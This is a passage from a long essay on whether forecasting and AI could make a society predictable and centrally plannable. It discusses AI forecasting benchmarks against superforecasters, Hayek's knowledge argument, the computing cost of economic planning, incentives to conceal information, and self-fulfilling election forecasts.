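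Törnberg and Uitermark accept that generative AI can help with this. Simulated people who use language can argue about norms, reinterpret them and persuade one another, which the simple agents of older models could not do. But it is hard to explain why a language model produces a particular decision, and very hard to check whether the simulation works as the real society does. The model was also trained on a great deal of social science, so its simulated people may reproduce published findings instead of independently confirming them. Its training text also overrepresents some languages and groups, which fits the uneven accuracy that Peng and colleagues found.

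Their main objection is that such simulations don't explain how institutions and historical inequalities shape what people do. In our city, interviews with a million voters might reveal their opinions quite well, but not who can remove names from the electoral register, which creditors could close the largest newspaper or whether the police would obey the mayor. A modeller could add courts, banks and police to the simulation, but would first have to find out how they work, and the most powerful people may have reasons to hide that.

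This objection is stronger against simulating a society from its individuals than against forecasting what the society will do. A forecaster can often predict what a central bank will do from its statements and past decisions, without simulating anyone. Törnberg and Uitermark observe that social physics has found no universal laws, but this doesn't rule out predictions that hold only in one place for a few months, and a planner may not need more than that.

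### Hit songs in parallel worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same small music market several times. They let 14,341 visitors to a website listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands, and randomly assigned each visitor to a group. In eight groups, or "worlds", visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Another group saw no download counts, and the researchers used its choices as a measure of each song's quality.

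All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but they produced different hits. A song ranked 26th in quality came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for those in between. The worlds differed more when the website listed songs by popularity, because early downloads then influenced later visitors more.

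The experiment comes close to isolating prediction error that no model could remove. Even a forecaster who knew the quality of every song and the tastes of the public couldn't have predicted in which world a middling song would become a hit without predicting the clicks of the first few visitors.

Nobody can rerun events outside the laboratory to measure directly how predictable they are. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely Twitter users would share a message, using extensive data about its content, its author and the author's past success. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. To find out whether more data would help, they simulated messages spreading through an artificial network similar to Twitter, about which they knew everything. They could predict the spread much better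 if all messages had the same appeal and the forecaster knew exactly what it was. The limit on accuracy fell a long way if the messages differed slightly in appeal or the forecaster was slightly uncertain about it. Martin and colleagues concluded that the limit for Twitter was probably not far above what their models had already achieved.

That limit applies to predictions made before anyone shares the message. In *Can Cascades Be Predicted?*, Justin Cheng and colleagues (2014) studied photos that Facebook users had already begun to share. They predicted whether the number of shares would double and were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The first shares provide information that did not exist when the photo was posted, so someone who keeps watching can predict much more than someone who must forecast everything at the start.

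### Experts and superforecasters

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on some 28,000 forecasts of political and economic events that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 284 experts over about two decades. On average the experts did little better than someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple statistical rules. Their accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast, and was close to chance for events five years away.

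Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later helped run a project in a forecasting tournament that the American government sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The project identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did consistently better than everyone else. The Hindustan Times, in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), describes a study by Mellers and colleagues which found that superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days in advance as ordinary forecasters were 60 days in advance. Both groups had access to the same public news, so much of the ordinary forecasters' error came from how they used the information.

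Some events in world politics can be predicted much further ahead than others. In a later study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

### AI systems against the best forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that breaks a question into parts, searches for news and combines several estimates. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and outside research, notes that most early claims that such systems matched the best human forecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known and may have appeared in the model's training data or search results. Two current benchmarks avoid this problem by using questions about events that have not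 happened yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of them, ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In the original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), the best language models did worse than superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

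The human scores were two years old, however. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters had forecast once, in July 2024, and largely alone, although they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

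Good Judgment also raised the possibility that AI systems were copying the markets. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price, which is effectively a crowd's estimate of the probability. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) calculated what someone would score by repeating that price. ForecastBench scores are based on the Brier score B, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The published index is (1 − √B) × 100, after an adjustment for how hard the questions were.

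| Forecaster, on market questions (August 2026) | Index |
|---|---|
| Someone who always answers 50 percent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest. Most systems therefore added nothing to what the crowd already knew. But the test models in the table could not search for news, so their low score without the price mainly shows how little a model can predict without current information.

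The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters who answer the same questions at about the same time. In the spring 2026 season, ten professionals answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots, which could not see the professionals' answers. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

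| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities that each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22 percent more probability than the bots did, for example 61 percent instead of 50. By summer 2026 this advantage had almost vanished. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the remaining difference was far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI models working from one standard prompt would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

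On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, one person built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, and it beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), on his blog Telling the Future, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. But he has also abandoned the view he held a year earlier, that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

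He had thought that a lack of tacit knowledge about how things usually turn out would limit AI. He now thinks that people often rely on this knowledge because a full analysis would take them too long, and an AI can do the analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which were public but which few human forecasters would have found and read. This kind of progress reduces the error that comes from missing data.

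All these contests mainly test short-term forecasts. The spring 2026 questions covered events between January and May, and the Cup lasts about four months. ForecastBench asks some questions about dates up to ten years away, but Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that only a fraction have answers so far, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

### Whether people are already near the limit

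In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that forecasts of such events have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

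The prediction has held so far, because the best AI systems have matched trained people but not clearly passed them. It has not been fully tested, because the Metaculus questions range from sport to car deliveries, and the professionals' combined score comes from a statistical average of their separate forecasts, which may be less accurate than a forecast they could reach by discussion as a team.

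Their explanation is less secure. Two forecasters can tie because both have reached the limit of what anyone could know, or because one is overtaking the other. The scores on Metaculus changed by almost 20 points between spring 2025 and summer 2026, so a tie in two seasons is weak evidence about the next few. If the bots' scores against professionals stay near zero for several years while the underlying models keep improving, that will be good evidence of a limit, whereas a rise well above zero would show that the professionals were not close to one.

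The best forecasters improve on market prices only slightly. This might mean that the prices leave little room for improvement, but it might also reflect which questions were asked. Dominus notes that about half of the market questions on ForecastBench had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100. These questions were nearly settled when forecasters saw them, so even a far better mind could gain little from them.

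### What would happen if

A planner needs answers to conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a market crash, and none of these contests provides them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks whether AI's success carries over to such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier and found the systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its researchers were preparing a new test.

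Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead a planner. Suppose bread in our city usually costs more in months when the main bridge is closed. A forecaster can correctly say that if the bridge closes in March, bread will probably cost more. But if storms both close the bridge and ruin the harvest, keeping the bridge open would not make bread cheaper. Alexander describes a plan to use Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test whether AI systems can tell correlation from causation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, which they can't do with a real city. It is unknown how well a score in the game would carry over to real societies.

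Long-range forecasts are even harder to test because the results take years. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, it put the chance at 7 percent, a forecast that nobody can score until 2040.

AI itself has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some of the experts he spoke to regard the underestimates as one long run of related errors that may not continue. Others suspect that starting from historical frequencies, as forecasters usually do, works badly for a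 technology changing so fast. Jobs, medicine and politics in our city in 2040 may all depend on how AI develops, so a forecaster who is wrong about AI could be wrong about them too.

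## Dispersed knowledge and the planning of an economy

Competitors in forecasting contests mostly work from the same public news. A planner running an economy would also need facts that never reach the news, such as which lorry has room for another pallet this afternoon. Economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority could use such facts, and their debate is the most developed version of the dispute about controlling society.

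Ludwig von Mises began the argument in 1920. As *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) explains, he thought common ownership would abolish the market in machines and factories, and with it the prices people need to compare different ways of making something. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself and change them whenever goods ran short or piled up. Friedrich Hayek then shifted the debate from calculation to knowledge.

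### Hayek's premises

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued roughly as follows, though he developed the fifth premise mainly in later work:

1. A single mind that knew every resource, technique and want could find the best use of everything by logic alone.
2. No mind knows all this. An economy depends on knowledge of particular times and places as well as on science. A shipper, for example, earns a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty.
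3. These circumstances change every day, so somebody has to respond quickly.
4. Much of this knowledge can't reach a central authority as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. Some of it is tacit.
5. Some of it doesn't exist until people compete for customers and suppliers.
6. Prices give each person a short summary of what has become scarce elsewhere, without anyone collecting the facts behind it.
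7. So an economy makes better use of knowledge when the people who have it make the decisions and prices coordinate them.

His example of the sixth premise was tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else, though hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. The price is an extreme case of lossy compression, a single number that is enough for a manufacturer to decide how much tin to use.

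Hayek was writing about human planners. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) restates Mises's problem as a formal question about whether any allocation can achieve a given goal, and it explicitly excludes a planner with the powers of a deity. A superintelligence would be neither a human committee nor a deity, so we should check which premises still hold for it.

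More computing power helps most directly with the first premise, where Hayek saw no difficulty in principle. C4SS, an anarchist think tank, notes that writers often conflate the problem of getting the knowledge with that of calculating what to do with it, which is also a serious problem.

### The cost of computing a plan

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised a method for such calculations in 1939, while working on plans for the plywood industry. Linear programming finds the plan that makes some total as large as possible within given limits. Suppose that a bakery's loaves are worth 2 each and its cakes 3. Each needs one unit of flour, but a loaf takes one unit of oven time and a cake takes two. With 100 units of flour and 150 of oven time, the problem is

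maximise 2L + 3C, subject to L + C ≤ 100 and L + 2C ≤ 150

where L is the number of loaves and C the number of cakes. The best plan is 50 of each, worth 250. One more unit of flour would allow 52 loaves and 49 cakes, worth 251, so flour has a "shadow price" of 1 per unit. The planner has found a price for flour although nobody bought or sold any. But the calculation had to start from the values of loaves and cakes.

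The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated what this would cost for a whole economy. According to Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the best guarantee for the number of arithmetic steps was proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to decide, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error that the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, the cost grows as n^3.5.

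Commercial software at the time could solve problems with 12 or 13 million quantities in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and he generously assumed it would take one second. The economist Alec Nove had put the number of different products in the Soviet Union of 1983 at 12 million, so the software could quickly compute a national plan that ignored location. Such a plan would not get goods to where people need them, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. Planning for 1,000 locations raises the number of quantities to 12 billion. A problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long to solve, so the one second becomes roughly 1,000 years.

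Accepting a rougher answer barely helps, because the computing time depends only on the logarithm of the error. Allowing an error of 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent halves the time. But the planner needs only a thousandfold speed-up to finish within a year, which is modest by the standards of this field. The mathematician Martin Grötschel calculated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, mostly because of better algorithms. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song found a method whose running time grows roughly as n^2.38. At that rate, a problem a thousand times larger would take about 14 million times as long, so one second would become five months. Their result is theoretical, and practical software may not achieve it. Still, a superintelligence that could improve both computers and algorithms would probably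 not need a thousand years to compute its plan.

A harder problem is that real production isn't linear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a plane however few passengers it carries, so a half-full flight costs more than half as much as a full one. Fixed costs like this make the planning problem "non-convex", and no general method solves all such problems quickly. Airlines schedule flights anyway by using good approximations.

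### Two proposals for planning

Under Lange's 1936 proposal, a planning board would avoid most of the calculation. Households would spend their incomes as they liked. The board would announce prices for machines and materials, and managers would choose the cheapest way to produce and expand output until one more unit cost as much as it sold for. If steel ran short, the board would raise its price. Shalizi objects that nobody knows how to compute the best prices any faster than the best plan. But Lange's board starts with a guess and corrects it, so it doesn't need to solve the whole problem in advance. The proposal still depends on managers following the rules when nobody can see whether they do. Near the end of his life, Lange thought a computer could replace the trial and error by solving the equations in under a second.

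The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell made the main later case for planning by computer in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They were answering claims like one that Nove quoted from a Soviet economist. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, that economist thought solving the equations for Ukraine's plan alone would take the whole population of the world millions of years. Cockshott and Cottrell replied that most products directly use only a few others. Bread, for example, takes flour and yeast but no ball bearings. Nearly every entry in a table of which products are used to make which others is therefore zero, and a computer can skip the zeros.

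Suppose that each of 12 million products directly uses 200 others. A table of how much of each product goes into every other then has 2.4 billion nonzero entries. A computer can start with the final goods that people want, add the inputs for those, then the inputs for the inputs, and so on. A hundred rounds take about 240 billion multiplications, or 24 seconds at ten billion a second. With 1,000 locations, the work takes a thousand times longer, or less than seven hours. This method only needs most pairs of products to have no direct link. It doesn't need the economy to be split into separate problems, which Shalizi rightly says is impossible because everything uses labour.

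However, it solves an easier problem than Shalizi's. It calculates what is needed to produce a chosen set of goods when each product has one fixed recipe, and it doesn't search for better recipes. Cockshott later found that an ordinary linear-programming package was too slow for very detailed tables, and proposed another algorithm.

A planner who wants to maximise output must also decide how much goods are worth relative to each other, such as how many towels a coat is worth. Shalizi doubts that any person or committee could have real preferences about millions of products in thousands of places. If people voted on summaries of the plan, officials would settle the details according to their own values. Cockshott and Cottrell proposed letting shoppers decide. Consumer goods would sell at prices that matched demand to the available supply, and planners would make more of those whose price was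 high relative to the labour needed to produce them. A superintelligence pursuing its own goal wouldn't have to reconcile everyone's preferences, but it would still have to work out what each product contributed to that goal.

### Markets face the same hard problems

Critics of planning sometimes compare a real planner with a perfect market. In the standard theory, a market reaches an equilibrium, a set of prices at which people want to buy exactly as much of everything as others want to sell. In 2009 Xi Chen, Decheng Dai, Ye Du and Shang-Hua Teng proved that, even for some fairly simple kinds of preference, finding these prices belongs to a set of problems that always have a solution but that nobody knows a fast general method for solving. Fast methods do exist for some other kinds of preference.

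The computer scientist Kamal Jain concluded that if a laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either. A market has many computers and many brains, but a problem whose difficulty grows exponentially would be too hard for them too. These results suggest that real markets do something easier than reaching equilibrium. A planner could also settle for something easier, so the results don't favour markets over planning.

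The economist Rob Axtell studied a market in which people trade in pairs whenever both gain. Shalizi reports that this gets close to an equilibrium in a time proportional to n² × log(1/ε). For 12 million goods, n² is about 40 billion times smaller than n^3.5. This process is faster, but its outcome depends on who happens to meet whom. A single computer with all the traders' information could imitate their trades, so the market's advantage must lie mainly in the information, as Hayek said.

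*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares several kinds of planning on one benchmark. According to the paper, the benchmark doesn't yet include a common discovery problem, so it can show which method allocates known resources well, but not which would discover unknown ones, such as the spare room on a half-empty steamer.

Dispersed information doesn't always require dispersed decisions. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of an election, in which millions of voters express their preferences and a central commission counts the votes. Large parts of a market economy also run on central decisions. Shalizi borrows Herbert Simon's image of a visitor from Mars who sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the landscape is green, because most people work inside organisations where managers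 give orders. Shalizi thinks planning within firms is workable partly because profit gives a firm a simple goal. Firms can also look up the prices of what they buy, which a planner who had abolished all markets could not do.

### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's second and fourth premises. Scanners and sensors record local facts, and programs that learn from examples can pick up skills nobody has written down. Retailers began using computers to make decisions for individual stores before AI worked well. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each shop should bake and which varieties to promote. By 1991 Walmart's computers were generating each store's replenishment orders from its live sales.

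Evidence on tacit knowledge is more recent. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers, some of whom received suggestions from an AI trained on earlier conversations. The suggestions raised the number of problems these workers solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the AI had learned some of the best workers' habits and passed them on. But every conversation in the study left a text record, whereas a baker who judges dough by touch leaves no such record unless somebody puts sensors in the kitchen.

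Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model compares a headquarters that owns all the assets with local managers who each own their own. Ownership matters because managers who own their shops have more reason to invest effort in them. If local knowledge can't leave the manager's head, the model favours local ownership. If it can, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

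where N is the number of shops, K is the number that headquarters can process, λ measures how much coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that value (without the multiplier) that the manager could get alone. With 1,000 shops and α = 0.5, a headquarters that can process only 100 of them needs a λ of about 15. One that can process them all needs only 1.5. AI increases K, so it can make centralisation worthwhile even if coordination has become no more valuable.

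The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it comes from a model of firms. The paper cites the decline of independent shops, whose share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. Information technology may have contributed, but chains also get better prices from suppliers.

In his reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb objects that knowledge could just as well flow from headquarters to local owners. A café franchise keeps much of its skill in marketing and supply at headquarters, while its local routines are already in a manual. With a capable AI, the owner of one café could do demand forecasting that used to take a large company. Goldfarb also sees no reason why only headquarters would have advanced AI, and he has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of firms. His objection is strong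 against the prediction that AI in general will centralise economies, but it is weaker if one system is far ahead of every other.

A central AI might also damage the source of its knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models an economy in which people get personal advice from AI. People usually pick up general and context-specific knowledge together, as MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains, so someone who stops learning about their own case also stops adding to what everybody knows. In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their own learning readily enough. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, uses a related model and finds that replacing specialised local AI systems with one global system makes learning worse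 on at least one subject.

These results are theoretical. The first assumes that general knowledge comes from people, but a superintelligence could run its own experiments. Still, a planner that told every baker exactly what to bake would eventually have no independent bakers to learn from.

### Reasons to hide what one knows

In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argues that AI will not make central planning work. He gives three reasons, each more serious than the last: AI needs more data than economists will ever have, a change of policy changes the behaviour the data describe, and people have no incentive to reveal what they know.

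He used monetary policy to illustrate the shortage of data. He wrote that a complex neural network needed about ten million labelled examples, whereas good quarterly figures for American output, consumption and investment provided only 292 observations from 1947 to 2019. Language models have since weakened this argument because they apply knowledge from a vast amount of text to tasks with few examples, but they can't add to the historical quarterly data.

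He illustrates the problem of incentives with his own department, which assigns about 32 professors to courses. The calculation takes a couple of hours in a spreadsheet. But a professor who wouldn't much mind teaching a large new course has no reason to say so, because it means extra work for no extra pay. If the department asked everyone to name a price for each course, as in Lange's kind of socialism, professors would exaggerate their reluctance to raise the price. They might even mislead their colleagues about their tastes from the day they were hired. The department would also have to judge how well they taught. In his view, no amount of computing power solves this problem, because the inputs are false. *Has Machine Learning Rendered Simple Rules Obsolete?*, a later version of the argument, again treats incentives as the most serious barrier.

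In 1958, local officials in China, under pressure to show success, reported grain harvests far larger than the real ones. The central government had plenty of data, but the data were wrong, and it took grain on the basis of such figures, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

A modern planner could have checked those harvests by satellite. It can also design rules that reward people for telling the truth. Suppose it needs a lorry tonight. Each driver secretly names a price, and the driver who names the lowest gets the job but is paid the second-lowest price. If a driver's real cost is 80 and the next driver asks for 100, the first driver receives 100 by truthfully asking for 80. Asking for more can't raise this payment and might lose the job, and asking for less risks driving at a loss. No driver gains by hiding their cost, so the planner learns what each driver's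 cost is.

Such rules fail if the drivers agree on their bids in advance, or if they expect the planner to use tonight's answers against them tomorrow. Soviet managers often concealed what their factories could produce, because a good year brought a higher target the next year. Fernández-Villaverde concedes that a scheme that elicits honest answers might exist for his department, but expects it to be too complicated to extend much further. A superintelligence could handle complicated schemes, but the professors would also have to understand them well enough to see that honesty was in their interest. The superintelligence could also infer costs from people's behaviour, until they learned to change their behaviour to mislead it.

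### Goods that nobody has invented yet

Every plan so far starts from a list of goods. The economist Abigail Devereaux argues in *Approaching the Singularity Behind the Veil of Incomputability* (2019) that this list keeps growing in ways no planner can foresee. She counts a social process as computable only if a machine can simulate it faster than it happens, and new goods keep adding to what the machine has to simulate. For example, a kitchen with 100 ingredients has about 75 million possible five-ingredient recipes, and one new ingredient adds nearly four million more.

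The numbers are correct, but neither a market nor a planner could examine every recipe. In a market, cooks try a few that seem promising and keep those that customers like. A central AI could also try a few, on thousands of volunteers if necessary. The market's advantage is that a cook with an odd idea can test it without anyone's permission. A planner could copy this by giving cooks ingredients and the freedom to experiment, but it would then be leaving some decisions to them.

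Devereaux also applies her argument to algorithmic governance, in which officials use programs to assess taxes, set benefits or direct the police. She warns that any large enough data set contains meaningless patterns. One program for ranking job applications gave the most weight to being named Jared and having played lacrosse at school as signs of a good worker. She expects private and mixed organisations to correct such mistakes faster than a government with no competitors. This is a reason for a central AI to keep testing its programs, and for people not to rely on an AI that can't be challenged.

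She relates her view to Hayek's claim that classifying any phenomenon takes an apparatus more complex than the phenomenon itself. Hayek worked out the idea in *The Sensory Order* and repeated it in his 1964 essay "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", which concludes that a science of society can usually predict only kinds of pattern. For example, an economist can predict that a low legal limit on the price of bread will cause shortages, but not which shop will run out first. Hayek's claim about complexity may be true of complete explanations, but the coarse-grained automata show that some features can be forecast accurately without a complete explanation.

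### Whether wealth and AI make planning harder

Szabo thought that societies become harder to plan as they grow richer, because people specialise more and satisfy more unusual tastes. The economist Benjamin Jones found, for example, that American inventors were becoming more specialised, working in larger teams and producing their first invention at a later age.

Landauer estimated that an adult holds a billion bits of knowledge. If 90 percent of what each resident of our city knows is common to everyone, the million residents together know about 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 terabytes, and each holds one part in 100,000. If specialisation reduces the common share to half, the total rises to 62.5 terabytes, and each resident holds one part in 500,000. Each person's share is then five times smaller, but a machine needs only four 20-terabyte hard drives instead of one to store the total. The machine still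 has to acquire the knowledge. Wealth makes this harder because rich societies have more specialists to learn from, but it also makes it easier because tills, barcodes and standard parts make their economies easier to record.

AI could speed up central planning, but it could also make the economy harder to plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a "red queen" scenario, in which machines multiply the number of situations that other machines must consider. Suppose that computers everywhere become a thousand times faster. If the computation needed to plan for n goods grows as n^3.5, a central AI could then handle only about seven times as many goods, whereas firms that design each product separately might offer a thousand times as many. If the computation grows only in proportion to n, as in Cockshott and Cottrell's method, the central AI would keep up.

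People can consume only a limited variety of physical goods. A million people who eat three meals a day can't eat more than three million different meals a day, however many recipes exist. Contracts, software and trading strategies have no such limit, and firms that want to outwit the planner can make them as intricate as they like and encrypt their plans. So abler AI in every firm could well keep finance too hard for a central AI to plan, without making bread production any harder to plan.

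This assumes that each firm's system works for that firm. If the firms all rent copies of one AI from a single owner, that owner might be able to see and change their plans, and the added complexity would give little protection. Goldfarb's point about competing models therefore matters here as much as any result about computation.

### Feeding the city

Suppose our city has 500 food shops with 10,000 products each. A planner has to choose five million order quantities a day, fewer than Shalizi's desktop computer could handle in a few minutes. Sales records show roughly what each shop will need. Spare stock covers most errors, and the next day's order can correct them.

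This part can work without prices. *Planned Economies*, Shalizi's annotated reading list, includes work by János Kornai and Béla Martos on control without price adjustment. In the simplest case, a shop orders more flour when its stock falls below a set level, and the mill does the same with grain, without anyone needing to know why bread is selling well.

If the main bridge closes, the market price of bread will rise on the far side, which gives drivers a reason to take the long way round. Poorer households will also get less, because markets supply only what people can pay for. A planner with live data on lorries and shelves could reroute deliveries at once and give every household the same ration. Britain rationed food during and after the Second World War using paper ration books and far less information, although the diet was monotonous.

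Planning becomes harder as an AI controls more of the economy. To choose between wheat for bread and wheat for animal feed, the AI can look up the world price, as long as farmers and traders elsewhere still set one. If it ran those farms too, it would have to calculate its own shadow prices, which would require honest answers about what each field and farmer could produce. It would also have to find out which new foods people would like before they went on sale. A planner that wanted the variety of a modern supermarket might do best to buy bread from independent bakers and let them keep any money they saved by cutting costs, while still deciding how much bread each household received.

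## Predictions that change what they predict

Voters may react to a forecast of the referendum, whereas shoppers don't buy more or less bread because a planner has forecast how much they will buy. Suppose a newspaper in our city publishes a poll a week before the vote, showing yes well ahead. Some yes supporters may stay at home because the result looks safe, and some undecided voters may join the winning side. Either reaction changes the vote that the poll describes. Social scientists call this effect reflexivity. Forecasts of physical systems mostly don't have it. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, gives the example of a weather forecast, which doesn't change the weather.

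*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it was about. Some forecasts defeat themselves. If a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. Other forecasts make themselves true, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, and the visitor clicks on it as a result.

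### A forecast that comes true after publication

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, showed that a public forecast can still be correct. Let p be the published forecast of the yes share, and R(p) the share that yes gets once voters have heard it. The forecast comes true if

R(p) = p

Suppose that 56 percent would vote yes if they heard no forecast, or heard that the race was tied. Every point above 50 in the forecast then costs yes half a point, because its supporters relax:

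R(p) = 56 − 0.5(p − 50)

If a pollster finds 56 percent support for yes in a private poll and publishes that figure, the forecast will be wrong, because yes then gets 53 percent. A published forecast of 53 percent is also wrong, because yes then gets 54.5. A forecast of 54 percent is correct, because yes gets exactly 54 percent when that figure is published.

Such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. A share can't be below 0 or above 100, so R(p) is at least p when p is 0 and at most p when p is 100. Without jumps, R(p) must therefore equal p for some p from 0 to 100. Voters come in whole numbers, so a real R moves in steps, but if each step is only a vote or two, some forecast will be right to within a vote or two.

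The result fails for larger jumps. Suppose the yes campaign sends out volunteers only if the forecast gives yes 50 percent or less, and yes gets 53 percent with the volunteers and 48 percent without them. Any forecast up to 50 then produces 53, and any forecast above 50 produces 48, so no forecast comes true. Perdomo (2025) gives a real example of such a threshold in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*: school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cut-off.

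Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can get around the jumps by choosing the forecast at random. In our example, it could announce 50 percent about 41 percent of the time and 50.1 percent the rest of the time. The average forecast and the average result would then both be about 50.06 percent. However, each announcement would still be wrong by two or three points, so this method helps little in a referendum that happens only once.

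### Finding the right forecast

The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of our voters believe the poll, each extra point in the forecast lowers the yes vote by a quarter of a point. A forecast of 54 then produces 55, and the correct forecast is 54.8. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

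Nobody knows R for real elections with much confidence. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, notes that published studies differ on how strongly polls draw voters towards the leading party or the trailing one. In a survey experiment with Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind.

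A forecaster can sometimes find the answer by trial and error. If our newspaper publishes a new poll every day, each reporting how people responded to the last, the forecasts run 56, 53, 54.5, 53.75, halving the distance to the correct forecast of 54 each time. But if each point in the forecast lowers the yes vote by one and a half points, the correct forecast is 52.4 and the series runs 56, 47, 60.5, moving further from it each time. A strong reaction therefore makes a correct forecast hard to find, even though one exists.

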